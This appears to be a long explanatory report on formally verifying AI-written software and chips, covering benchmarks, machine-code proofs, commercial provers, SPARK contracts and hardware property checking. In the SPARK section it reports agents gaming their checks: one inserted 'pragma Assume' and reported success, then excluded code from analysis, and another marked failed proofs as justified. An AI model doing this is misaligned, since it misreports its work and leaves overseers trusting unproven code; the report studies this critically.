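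CodeLogician's own answers served as the answer key, so its perfect score was guaranteed rather than measured, and the gap is just 100% minus each model's score. If CodeLogician had mistranslated a program, its wrong answer would have counted as correct, and a model that read the code properly would have lost points. The benchmark therefore can't detect errors in the translation, the step where CodeLogician is most likely to go wrong.

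The lowest score also comes from a question without a single natural answer. For a program that plans freight routes, the models had to say how many "distinct routing scenarios" exist for sea transport under geopolitical tension. ImandraX counted 117 regions. Three models gave 14 or 15, roughly the three levels of tension times the five kinds of weather. Those answers miss distinctions that affect the program's behavior, but the region count depends on how someone sets up the analysis. The scoring is also harsh, giving only 0.5 to an answer that is off by one. Gemini's estimate of 60 gets about 0.15, hardly more than the 0.13 for GPT-5.2's estimate of 3. Without this measure, the average score rises from 0.57 to 0.63.

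Questions about whether a property always holds are more informative, because they have a definite answer. One question was whether urgent, valuable air freight always triggers emergency routing once the program approves the route. It does, because the program requires three of four conditions, and air freight is always fast enough to meet the third. GPT-5.2 and Gemini got this right, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected itself midway, and Grok got it wrong. An engine that settles such questions by proof has an advantage, provided its formal model matches the code.

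A fairer test would score both CodeLogician and the rival models against correct answers that people had established independently. It would also let the rival models run the programs and write their own tests, as coding assistants normally do. Lin and colleagues have published their data and scripts, which others could use as a starting point. They also plan to supplement the language-model graders with tests generated from regions. Those tests would make the grading more consistent, but they would still rely on CodeLogician's translation being correct.

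## Can AI-written software be delivered with a proof?

Imandra's CodeLogician checks existing programs. Several companies now want AI to write a program and its proof together, so that the customer gets both.

They expect demand because coding agents write more code than people can read. Harmonic's product page, *Aristotle*, opens with "Your agents write more code than your team can review." AI also finds flaws faster. *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, an October 2026 Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that researchers had recently used AI to find critical bugs in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, setting off a global rush to patch them.

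AI makes proofs less work to produce. Experts took years to verify seL4, an operating-system core with only about 8,700 lines of C. The formal-methods firm Galois argues in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI can automate the slowest parts of such work, so developers could prove that vulnerabilities are absent instead of racing to fix them. Harmonic and Galois both profit if customers believe this, but several projects from the fall of 2026 provide evidence about whether it is true.

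### One C function and three kinds of correctness

"Correct" can mean several things, even for a very short program. Suppose a client sends a server a message and asks for its first n bytes back, to confirm that the connection still works. This C function prepares the reply:

```c
size_t reply(char *out, const char *req, size_t req_len, size_t n)
{
    if (n > req_len) n = req_len;
    memcpy(out, req, n);
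    return n;
}
```

The `if` line limits the reply to the length of the request, and `memcpy` copies the bytes. In 2014 the encryption library OpenSSL turned out to lack such a check, a flaw known as Heartbleed. A client could send one byte, ask for 64,000 back, and receive whatever lay next to its message in the server's memory, which could include passwords.

The most basic property is memory safety, which means that the function never reads or writes outside the memory it may use. Proving this requires assumptions about the caller: `req` holds at least `req_len` bytes, `out` has room for as many, and the two don't overlap. A memory-safe program can still compute the wrong result. *Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust* (Pasham, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who types a minus sign instead of a plus.

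A functional specification defines what the function should compute. Here, the returned length must be the smaller of n and `req_len`, and every byte of the reply must equal the corresponding byte of the request. Harmonic uses a weaker property to illustrate its product: "The response is never longer than the request." The table shows which versions of the function satisfy each property.

| Version | No memory errors | Never longer than the request | Right length and right bytes |
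|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Without the `if` line | No | No | No |
| Copies nothing and returns 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fills the reply with zeros | Yes | Yes | No |

Fitness for purpose is whether the program does what its users need. The function as printed has every property in the table, but it would be wrong in OpenSSL. It shortens the reply to a request for too much data, while the internet standard for these messages requires the server to silently discard such a request. An engineer who knows the standard can add that rule to the specification, but a proof would not reveal that the rule is missing.

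The caller can also undo the guarantee by passing the wrong length. Suppose the server reuses a 4,096-byte block of memory for all messages and passes 4,096 as `req_len` when the current message has five bytes. The client could then receive data left over from someone else's message, even though every read stays inside the block.

### Anthropic and Theorem turn tests into theorems

In October 2026 Anthropic published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, which describes the results of a collaboration with Theorem, a formal-methods company. It reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. People wrote these libraries, so the study tests whether AI can supply proofs for ordinary software, not whether AI-written software is correct.

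According to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), the libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing. A fuzz test runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and checks whether it crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that takes a block of bytes and passes it to the library.

The researchers converted these tests into specifications automatically. Each specification keeps the test's entry point but covers every input under 64 MB, instead of only the ones a fuzzer tries. For each input, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 entry points meet their specifications.

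Using existing tests as specifications is clever because human developers chose what to test before anyone thought of proving it, so Claude could not pick an easier theorem. But the proofs have the same gaps as the tests. No theorem covers a function that no entry point reaches. A program can also exit normally with the wrong answer. A decompression library that always returned an empty file would pass unless the test asserted that compressing and then decompressing a file gives back the original. A maintainer could find unreached functions by measuring which code the tests reach, but a missing assertion is harder to notice because someone has to think of it.

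The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them as it could a proof about source code. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives their total length as about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, more than four times as long as Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A program with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Rocq checks the proofs automatically, but people still have to trust the formal models of RISC-V and Linux and the translation of tests into specifications.

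The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including buffer overflows and logic errors, and Claude prepared fixes. For most users, the fixes are probably more useful than the proofs, because a fix to the source code helps everyone who compiles the library, while a proof about one RISC-V program doesn't apply to a version compiled for another processor.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledge this limit, noting that most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to a different standard C library, glibc. (With dynamic linking, a program loads shared code when it starts, so that code may differ from the code present during the proof.) OpenNET adds that the models leave out problems caused by multithreading, where several parts of a program run at once, and by malfunctioning hardware.

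### From RISC-V to the computers people use

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows that the common setup, x86 with glibc, is much harder to verify than the one in Anthropic's study, which used RISC-V and a simpler library. Before a program's own code begins, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as the simpler library does on RISC-V. On the processor Leip's team chose, glibc's routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions, against 14 in the simpler library.

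The security firms Zellic and V12 started their project in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had proved a security property for complete runs of an x86 program with glibc. Among other conditions, the theorem assumes a specific processor and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory. It also allows the program to crash during startup. The program is single-threaded and statically linked, so the proof doesn't cover multithreading or dynamic linking, the two gaps that affect the most software.

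### Beyond "it doesn't crash"

Anthropic and Theorem also tried to prove that software computes the right results, not merely that it doesn't crash. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression format, conforms to its published standard. The researchers also used AI to generate an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior.

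The formal description could itself be wrong, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and the roughly 850 mismatches were known edge cases. This is a good way to test the description because the interpreter provably follows it, so a mismatch with CPython usually means that the description differs from real Python. But the method needs a trusted program to compare with, which new software rarely has.

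Most programs have no published standard either. A logic bug is behavior that conflicts with rules the developers had in mind but may never have written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tested four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. A proof that a program won't crash can't replace this search, because it doesn't cover the unwritten rules.

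### Harmonic's Aristotle for C

Harmonic began selling code verification for C and the chip-design language Verilog on October 27, 2026. Customers pay for what they use, and EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) reports that the company did not disclose a price.

A compiler first translates the customer's C code into Lean. It contains no language model, and it always produces the same Lean code from the same program. It uses separation logic, a way of reasoning about separate blocks of memory independently. A proof about writing to `out`, for example, doesn't have to show again that `req` is unchanged.

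This is safer than CodeLogician's approach, in which a language model writes the formal model. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that fixing a faulty rule in a mechanical translator corrects every translation that used it, whereas correcting a language model's output fixes only that output and teaches the developer little about the next. But a mechanical translator can repeat the same mistake consistently, so Tolmach and Klaus also want someone to verify it or validate it independently. Harmonic's customers must also trust the ordinary C compiler that produces the program they run. Anthropic's proofs about machine code avoid both risks.

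The properties come from three sources, with different risks:

- Users can write assertions in the C code, which the compiler translates into Lean theorems. These mean what the programmer wrote, which may be less than the programmer wanted.
- Users can describe a property in English, and AI writes the theorem. The theorem may be unfaithful to the description.
- Aristotle can analyze the code and suggest properties. These may describe what the code does instead of what it should do. From the C function above, it might suggest that the reply has the smaller of the two lengths, which is true of the code but conflicts with the standard.

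Aristotle then looks for a proof, which Lean's kernel checks. Each property comes back as proved, with a list of assumptions; refuted, with a counterexample; or unresolved. The customer can easily recognize a false alarm by running the counterexample on the original program, but has no such test for a false "proved" caused by a bad translation. The "unresolved" label is useful, but it applies only to properties that someone thought to state.

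Harmonic's main example in C is LibTomMath, a library for arithmetic with very large integers. Harmonic reports code that is 31% to 38% faster and proved to meet the same specification. This suggests a commercial use for proofs that has little to do with security. Developers hesitate to rewrite delicate code that works, and a proof lets them accept a faster version without studying every optimization in it.

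However, the specification protects only the properties it states. Programs use large-integer arithmetic in cryptography, where an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from small differences in running time. If a specification covers only numerical results, a faster version of the code could introduce a timing leak and still meet the specification. Anyone reusing an old specification for new code should therefore check whether it omits any desirable properties of the old code.

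The second example comes from the DIII-D fusion facility in San Diego. According to EconoTimes, a workshop abstract describes how a team affiliated with General Atomics gave Aristotle a research paper and a 254-word prompt. In four hours, Aristotle recreated C code for a calculation from the facility's plasma control system and wrote a Verilog version for a reprogrammable chip. It then proved on the first attempt that the two versions agree bit for bit. Harmonic quotes Mitchell Clark of DIII-D as saying that Aristotle also verified the safety of the C code.

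Here AI wrote both programs and the proof, so the exercise comes close to what the companies promise. The research paper served as an informal specification, but proving that the two programs agree doesn't prove that either matches the paper. If Aristotle had put the same wrong formula in both, they would still agree. DIII-D could detect such an error because it already had its own implementation for comparison. A customer who asks for a new algorithm would need either a physicist to check the formula or measurements with known answers to test the program against.

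### TensorLean and the programs that run AI models

GPU kernels are small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of AI models on graphics processors. Developers increasingly let language models write them, and test the results too loosely. They usually try a few random inputs of one fixed size and accept results close to a reference, so a kernel that fails on other sizes can pass. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shrestha (2026) ran twelve stricter tests on 2,638 AI-written kernels that had passed a public system's tests. By this standard, 39.5% were clearly broken.

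Shrestha's verifier still relies on running examples, while TensorLean, from Columbia University and the security company CertiK, aims to prove code correct. Sutter (2026), in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*, reports that TensorLean proved 83 of 149 kernel instances correct, and that the other 66 led the researchers to 38 bugs in six projects. They reported all the bugs to those projects. Many of the kernels come from FlashAttention, which computes a central step in language models.

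A developer writes the specification in Lean as a formula on tensors (arrays of numbers), using the operation names from the AI library PyTorch. Separate parts of the specification state how the data sits in memory, which memory the kernel may change, how much numerical error is acceptable, and what conditions the inputs must meet. TensorLean then tries to prove that the kernel finishes, that its output is correct within the tolerance, that it changes only the memory it is allowed to, and that it has no data races. In a data race, two threads use the same memory at the same time and at least one writes to it, so the result can depend on which thread goes first.

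Thousands of threads can interleave in far too many ways to check separately, so TensorLean records which operations must happen before which others and uses this to prove that no race can occur for any thread or loop iteration. Every schedule then leaves the same final memory, so the tool can analyze the kernel as if it ran sequentially. It shows that the algebra matches the specification exactly, then bounds the rounding error separately. Imandra's proof about trading fees, by contrast, used exact numbers and left rounding out.

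One of the bugs was a data race in FlashAttention-4 that had never appeared in 17,760 test runs. Even with that many runs, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs would go undetected about one time in six.

The specifications total 10,278 lines, against 151,285 lines of kernel source, so reviewing them is realistic, especially for someone who knows PyTorch. The tool always tries to prove the same four properties, so a developer can't forget to check for data races. But a developer can still set too loose a tolerance or assume too much about the inputs, which would make the proof easier. The proofs also go only as far as PTX, an intermediate language that Nvidia's software translates into the processor's own instructions.

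### When AI writes the code and the proof

Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library implemented entirely by language models. It comes with Lean proofs that each algorithm's assembly code matches its specification on six processor families. The proofs also cover constant-time behavior, meaning that running time doesn't depend on secret data, a property that a purely numerical specification wouldn't cover.

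Cryptography is a favorable case for delivering AI-written software with a proof. Experts have published exact definitions of the algorithms, so outsiders can compare a Lean specification with a document that the specification's author didn't write. Cryptographers also know from experience that a program's timing matters.

Larger systems need more judgment about what to specify. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents verified the reference implementation of Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol. People guide one agent as it writes the specification. Other agents then search for proofs without supervision, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. Without this division, an agent trying to finish a proof might weaken the statement it has to prove.

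The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor definitions. The trusted part is only 0.4% of the total, but still long enough for people to overlook a missing property. The proofs establish properties much closer to what users want than the absence of crashes, such as forward secrecy, which protects past messages if somebody later steals a key.

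Axiom's backers make a broader claim on weaker evidence. When the company raised money in March 2026, its investors Matt Kraning and C.C. Gong wrote that businesses using AI-generated code risk both wrong outputs and "attack surfaces no one anticipated", and that Axiom eliminates both risks. SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M* (2026) supports the claim with AxiomProver's perfect score on the Putnam mathematics competition and its proof of a conjecture in number theory, but cites no results on code-verification benchmarks.

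Skill at proving theorems should help with code, as Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries suggest. But Putnam problems are stated precisely, and software customers often can't state what they need that precisely. Memory safety blocks some attacks that nobody anticipated, because one general property rules out a whole class of them. Other attacks exploit behavior that the specification permits, and a proof can't exclude those until somebody anticipates them.

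### How to notice a missing property

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, argue that specification and modeling are now the bottleneck. Their firm sells expertise in both, but they also cite outside research, including a study in which language models wrote specifications for Verus, a tool for verifying programs written in Rust. Some specifications left out assumptions about inputs, some accepted wrong outputs, and some rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures.

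Another research team asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a system that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. Claude essentially returned the model from the appendix of the paper that introduced etcd's underlying algorithm. The answer passed every check but had little to do with etcd's actual code. Across leading AI models, answers to such requests scored close to 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real program.

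Even a flawed formal model can help find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude formalize one of the company's software toolkits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. A developer can check each fix against the real code, but has nothing comparable to check when given a proof that no bugs remain.

The most reliable safeguard is a specification that somebody wrote for another purpose, such as a fuzz test or a cryptographic standard. Where none exists, a developer can plant faults in the program and try the proof again. Harmonic's property, for example, requires that the response is never longer than the request. The proof fails, as it should, if the developer deletes the `if` line from the C function, but it still succeeds if the function fills the reply with zeros, because the specification doesn't cover the reply's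 content. AI makes such experiments easy to repeat. However, they reveal only gaps related to the faults a developer thinks of planting, and a developer who had never read the standard would not think to test whether the server discards oversized requests.

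## What do long-established formal-methods vendors offer for AI-written code?

AdaCore, TrustInSoft, Certora and Galois were selling proofs about software before language models could write much of it. They now argue that the same tools suit AI-written code, because a proof doesn't depend on who wrote the program. TrustInSoft's *Acceleration Does Not Replace Verification* points out that code that can overflow a buffer is flawed "regardless of its origin". This is true of the code, but the firms also let AI do other parts of the job, sometimes including writing the specification, and a prover can't catch a mistake in the specification.

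### What the four firms sold before AI

AdaCore sells tools for SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada that restricts features which make proofs difficult, such as pointers. Its proof tool, GNATprove, turns a program into logical formulas and passes them to SMT solvers. Customers choose a level of proof. "Silver" means proving that the program has no run-time errors, such as overflows and reads outside an array. "Gold" adds chosen properties of what the program computes, and "Platinum" is the highest level. AdaCore's customers build aircraft, trains, cars and weapons. *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* names NVIDIA as one of the few companies that prove their critical software correct with SPARK.

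TrustInSoft's tools analyze C, C++ and Rust code. The company's *Automation vs. Assurance* says they prove the absence of run-time errors and memory vulnerabilities. Such analyzers track every value a variable could have. If an array has ten elements and the index always lies between 0 and 9, the access is safe for every input. The tool may overestimate the range and raise a false alarm, but it shouldn't miss a real error of the kinds it covers. The company's customers write software for devices. One of them, Telit Cinterion, makes modules that connect machines to mobile networks.

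Certora checks smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money. In slides for the 2024 FMCAD conference, Certora says this is a good market for proofs because the code is short, it often has a natural specification, and its bugs occur in rare scenarios that make them hard to find. The slides list $232 million in losses from rounding errors alone. One customer, the lending platform Euler, bought a proof for its second version after an attacker exploited the first in 2023.

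Galois mostly sells its experts' work. According to its website, it started out in cryptography for the US government and created Cryptol, a language for defining cryptographic algorithms exactly. An engineer can prove that a fast implementation gives the same output as the Cryptol definition for every input. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* reports such proofs for the encryption algorithm AES-256-GCM and the hash function SHA-384. The proofs also rule out memory errors, but not timing leaks or other side channels.

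### A contract and its proof obligations

Suppose an airline pays refunds out of an account. This SPARK procedure makes one payment:

```ada
procedure Pay_Refund (Balance : in out Natural; Amount : Natural)
  with Pre  => Amount <= Balance,
       Post => Balance = Balance'Old - Amount
is
begin
   Balance := Balance - Amount;
end Pay_Refund;
```

The two lines after `with` are the contract. The precondition, `Pre`, is what the calling program must ensure before the call. The postcondition, `Post`, is what the procedure guarantees in return. `Balance'Old` is the balance before the procedure runs, and `Natural` means a whole number that is at least 0.

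From this text GNATprove derives proof obligations, which are formulas that must hold if the program is to meet its contract and avoid run-time errors. The subtraction produces one, because its result must not be negative. With b for the balance and a for the amount, it is

b ≥ 0 and a ≥ 0 and a ≤ b ⇒ b − a ≥ 0.

The solver searches for values that satisfy the left side but not the right, and finds none. If the programmer deletes the precondition, the solver finds a counterexample, b = 0 and a = 1. The new balance must also match the postcondition, which follows directly here.

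As a third obligation, GNATprove must show that a ≤ b wherever another procedure calls `Pay_Refund`, so part of the proof depends on the calling code. Longer programs also need annotations inside the code to guide the prover. The most common is a loop invariant, a statement that holds when a loop starts and after each pass through it.

### Code, annotations and specifications

AI can write any of these parts, and the consequences of a mistake differ.

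| What AI writes | Example of a mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code | `Balance := Balance + Amount` | The prover can't establish the postcondition |
| Annotation | An assertion, before the subtraction, that `Amount < Balance` | The prover can't establish the assertion, because the two may be equal |
| Specification | `Post => Balance <= Balance'Old` | The proof succeeds |

The prover checks the code against the contract, and it must prove each assertion or invariant before using it. A useless annotation therefore wastes time but can't make a false result pass. However, the prover has nothing to check the contract itself against. Under the weak postcondition in the last row, a procedure that pays nothing or one that empties the account would pass.

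Contracts on internal procedures behave more like annotations. If AI makes an internal postcondition too strong, the procedure's code fails the proof, and if AI makes it too weak, the proof fails in any caller that needs the missing part. This supports the advice in AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) to review the public procedures and their contracts carefully and give the rest a cursory look.

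SPARK has legitimate ways to skip a check, and AI agents use them. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an experiment at secunet, a German security company, in which agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote security software in SPARK. When one agent couldn't prove some obligations, it inserted `pragma Assume`, which makes the prover accept a statement without proof, and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded code from the analysis instead. Philipp couldn't ban exclusions because code that communicates with the network needs them.

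Philipp's agent changed what the checker had to prove. This is a different problem from hallucinated proofs, which the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann has argued don't matter because the checker rejects them (Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*). A customer should therefore have the tools list every assumption, exclusion and dismissed warning, and have a person read the list.

Philipp also found two faults that no proof obligation covered. In FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers, the agent's encoder packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the scheme. The encoder passed the proofs and the official test cases for that version but failed the test cases for the larger ones. In SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the standard computes each session key from a hash of K, H and X in that order, but the agent used the order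 K, X, H. The connection seemed to open normally, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, the most widely used implementation.

The FrodoKEM proofs covered only run-time errors, so the case is closer to a missing specification, although Philipp classifies it as a correct proof of a wrong specification. The remedy came from outside both the proof and the agent. If the agent had written both ends of the SSH connection, both could have contained the same mistake, as happened with Aristotle's two programs for DIII-D.

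### AdaCore's experiments with agents

AdaCore is unusually frank on its blog about what went wrong. For the April 2026 post cited above, product manager Tony Aiello asked an agent to translate part of a US Air Force drone research platform from C++ into SPARK. The agent quickly produced about 1,000 lines that compiled, and fixed several bugs by comparing the translation's output with the original's.

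The agent then failed to prove the absence of run-time errors and marked the failed checks as justified. It had nested the code more than ten levels deep and copied general-purpose number types from C++, which allow values so large that nobody could rule out an overflow. Aiello worked with the agent on and off for a couple of weeks to get much of the code through the prover.

Some of the code could not be proved because it was wrong. The C++ original could compute a negative or nearly infinite width for the strip of ground a sensor covers, and the agent had copied the fault. The failed proof revealed it, whereas tests comparing the two versions would have missed it because both contained it. Aiello put the lessons into a "skill", a file of instructions for agents, and reports that an agent using the first draft completed the proof by itself.

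AdaCore's *MARS Rover GNC* (2026) reports that by July an agent needed about four hours to prove that software estimating a simulated rover's position had no run-time errors. Aiello calls this work autonomous, although he had first told the agent to tighten the number types and had corrected its reasoning about them.

A precondition can leave a hard problem to the calling program, as the next step shows. The four-hour proof holds only if the estimate stays within certain limits. The software updates the estimate 25 times a second but gets a GPS correction only twice a second, so verifying the calling program requires a proof that the estimate stays within those limits through 13 updates in a row. The agent wrote contracts that would establish this, but it and Aiello couldn't prove them for floating-point numbers, and one lemma they tried was false. Aiello fell back on weaker contracts, but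 two of the postconditions still had no proof, so he had the program check them as it runs and raise an error if they fail.

That outcome is hard to reconcile with AdaCore's *July 2026 Digest* (2026), which tells customers that Silver proves an application "can never crash". The proof assumes that the preconditions hold at the program's edges and that the compiler works correctly. Anthropic avoided the compiler assumption by proving properties of machine code. If the program calls a library in another language, the SPARK proof also relies on what the programmer states about that library, as AdaCore explains in another post. The digest adds that customers have reported "up to 70% fewer defects" in Silver code than in C and C++, but it names neither the customers nor a study.

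AdaCore has since extended its claims. Its *Content by M. Anthony Aiello* advertises an experiment in which AI wrote three cryptographic algorithms from the US National Security Agency's Cryptol definitions and proved them at Platinum level, "with no human guidance". Someone else wrote the specification, which removes the largest risk. The remaining risk is in translating Cryptol into SPARK contracts, where standard test cases can catch many errors.

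In November 2026 AdaCore promoted GNAT Foundry, which combines AI-generated code with SPARK proofs, under the slogan that it "proves every line" (AdaCore, *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*). However, a proof covers only specific properties, so proven code can still contain bugs. For example, secunet's SSH code was free of run-time errors, but one line had swapped fields. Also in November, AdaCore announced work with Carnegie Mellon researchers on Verus, the proof tool for Rust (Barker 2026, *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust*).

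### TrustInSoft, Certora and Galois

TrustInSoft (2026) added AI to its analyzer in April. The AI writes test drivers, which call the code under analysis, and stubs, which stand in for missing parts such as a sensor. TrustInSoft says this saves effort while "preserving the rigor" that certification requires. That depends on somebody reviewing the stubs, because the stubs determine which cases the analysis covers. For example, a real sensor might return a number from 0 to 100, or −1 when it fails. If the AI writes a stub that returns only 0 to 100, the analyzer could correctly show that the number is safe to use as an array index for those values, but the device could still read outside the array when the sensor fails. A mistake in a stub is therefore more like a mistake in the specification than a mistake in the code. TrustInSoft supports its claims with a quote from a Telit Cinterion vice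 president, who mentions faster processes and "full confidence" but gives no figures.

Certora (2025) launched AI Composer, an open-source tool that runs Certora's prover while a language model writes a smart contract. Certora promises that every AI-generated snippet follows "mathematical safety rules" before it runs. This promise describes how the tool works, but doesn't measure how often it produces a usable contract or how many attacks the rules would stop. *Harnessing LLMs to generate secure code*, by Sagiv and Toman, presents Certora's broader plan to derive a verified contract from an informal specification. The prover can't check the translation of the informal specification into a formal one. That may be a small risk for a lending platform with a well-known safety property, but a novel financial product has no such property to reuse.

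Galois lists generating specifications, proving theorems and verifying AI-generated code among its proposed uses for AI, but its published experience is more modest. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code can complete many complex proof steps on its own but still needs a human "project manager". It describes one practitioner's experience with an early version of the tool and does not give a success rate.

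### What a proof costs now

The usual baseline for verification effort is seL4, a verified operating-system core. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying it took about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on the proof itself and the rest on reusable tools and libraries. At 1,800 working hours a year, the 11 person-years come to more than two hours for each of the 8,700 lines of C.

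Philipp's figures look much better than seL4's, but they are for a far easier task, proving only the absence of run-time errors. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires. FrodoKEM, the SSH program and a third module together took Philipp about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in language-model fees. The SSH code alone has 3,800 lines, so supervision averaged at most about 15 seconds per line.

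It is fairer to compare this work with the same kind of proof done by hand. A junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a comparable FrodoKEM implementation and proof, against about six hours of supervision with AI. Philipp's claim that costs fell by a factor of 20 to 40 comes from this comparison, and the lower figure allows for review and for building the agent's skill file. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative, and it is based on one module and one junior developer.

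Philipp also reports that GNATprove proved 49,280 obligations across the collection. About a tenth of them, 5,039, belong to a human-written component. Most of the modules have no proof that they compute the right result. The exceptions include AES and the SHA hash functions, whose mathematics is simple enough to model.

In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, AdaCore's product chief, Ochem (2026), reports a smaller but useful time saving on existing code. An agent took about an hour to repair a seven-year-old proof that no longer worked with the current prover, although the code was still correct. Ochem had expected the repair to take several days and had put it off for years. The old code already contained its specification and much of the reasoning, so this was the kind of work in which the prover catches the agent's mistakes.

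Success rates have probably risen too, though the tests differ. *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (Cramer and McIntyre, 2025) describes Marmaragan, a tool that adds annotations to existing programs. Philipp reports that Marmaragan completed the proofs for 50.7% of its benchmark. A year later, Philipp's agents wrote the code as well as the annotations, and finished every module they attempted.

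## How are chips formally verified, and what does AI add?

Chip design is the established commercial market for formal verification because chip bugs are harder to fix than software bugs, which a company can usually correct with an update. A chip maker has to change the design, manufacture it again and sometimes replace chips it has already sold. AI companies that enter this market compete with tools engineers have relied on for decades.

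The best-known failure dates from 1994. Intel's Pentium processor divided numbers using a lookup table that was missing five entries. Most divisions came out right, but 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel offered to replace the chips and took a charge of $475 million. When Intel formally verified a later processor, the Pentium 4, it found about 100 logic bugs.

*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that verification of all kinds takes 60–70% of a chip's development cost and schedule. Most of this work is simulation, which runs the design on chosen or random inputs. Siemens, which sells verification tools, reported in 2024 that more than 85% of hardware projects still had critical bugs in their first manufactured chips.

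The main formal tools are Cadence's Jasper, Synopsys's VC Formal and Siemens's Questa. Vendors typically license such tools for a fixed term, often two or three years, and the number of licenses limits how many jobs a customer can run at once.

One common use of formal verification is equivalence checking, which compares a circuit with a reference circuit. As Müller, Nadeem and Drechsler explain in *Scalability Matters*, the tool gives both circuits the same inputs and uses a solver to check whether any output can differ. Engineers use this to confirm that the gates generated by software match the code they wrote. In general, the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ input combinations. Müller and colleagues avoid this exponential growth for a processor's arithmetic unit by splitting the problem into small pieces,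 and their method works for numbers of up to 128 bits.

The other main use is property checking, which proves that a design always follows a stated rule. Most of the new AI tools help with this.

### A two-client arbiter

Chip designers write register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in the language Verilog or its extension SystemVerilog. The code describes how the values stored in the chip change at each tick of its clock. An arbiter is a small circuit that decides who may use a shared resource, such as a path to memory. This one has two clients, which make requests through `r1` and `r2` and receive grants through `g1` and `g2`:

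```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (rst) begin
    t1 <= 1;         t2 <= 0;
    g1 <= 0;         g2 <= 0;
  end else begin
    t1 <= t2;        t2 <= t1;
    g1 <= r1 && t1;  g2 <= r2 && t2;
  end
```

The bits `t1` and `t2` record whose turn it is and swap values every cycle. A client that makes a request on its turn gets a grant in the next cycle.

The two grants must never be on together. An engineer writes this rule as an assertion, `!(g1 && g2)`, usually in a language called SystemVerilog Assertions. The engineer can also write assumptions, which restrict the inputs the tool considers.

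In a bounded check, a solver determines whether any sequence of requests can turn on both grants within k cycles of reset. Each cycle has four possible combinations of requests, so ten cycles allow more than a million sequences, but a single formula covers them all. If the solver finds no counterexample, the assertion holds for the first k cycles. Now suppose a designer adds a 16-bit counter that mistakenly turns on both `t1` and `t2` when it overflows, after 65,536 cycles. A check of the first 100 cycles would still pass.

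Induction can prove the assertion for all time. The tool first shows that the grants are not both on after reset. It then tries to show that if this holds in one cycle, it also holds in the next.

For this arbiter, the second step fails. The tool finds a state in which `t1` and `t2` are both on and both grants are off. If both clients then make a request, both get a grant. The real circuit never enters this state, because reset turns on only `t1` and swapping keeps exactly one of the two bits on. But the assertion covers only the grants, so it doesn't rule this state out.

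Adding the helper assertion `!(t1 && t2)` solves this. The helper holds after reset, and swapping the turn bits preserves it. With at most one turn bit on, at most one grant can follow, so the tool can now prove both assertions together. In the version with the faulty counter, the helper is false, so the proof correctly fails.

A design with n bits of state has 2ⁿ possible states. The arbiter has four bits, so it has 16 possible states, but it can reach only four of them. *Week 13* (2024), a page of Harvard teaching material, estimates that a simple 32-bit processor with one kilobyte of cache has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with about 3,000 digits. Tools use formulas that describe many states at once, but on hard assertions they can still run for months without an answer, leaving the engineer with a bounded result.

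### Assertions that pass for the wrong reason

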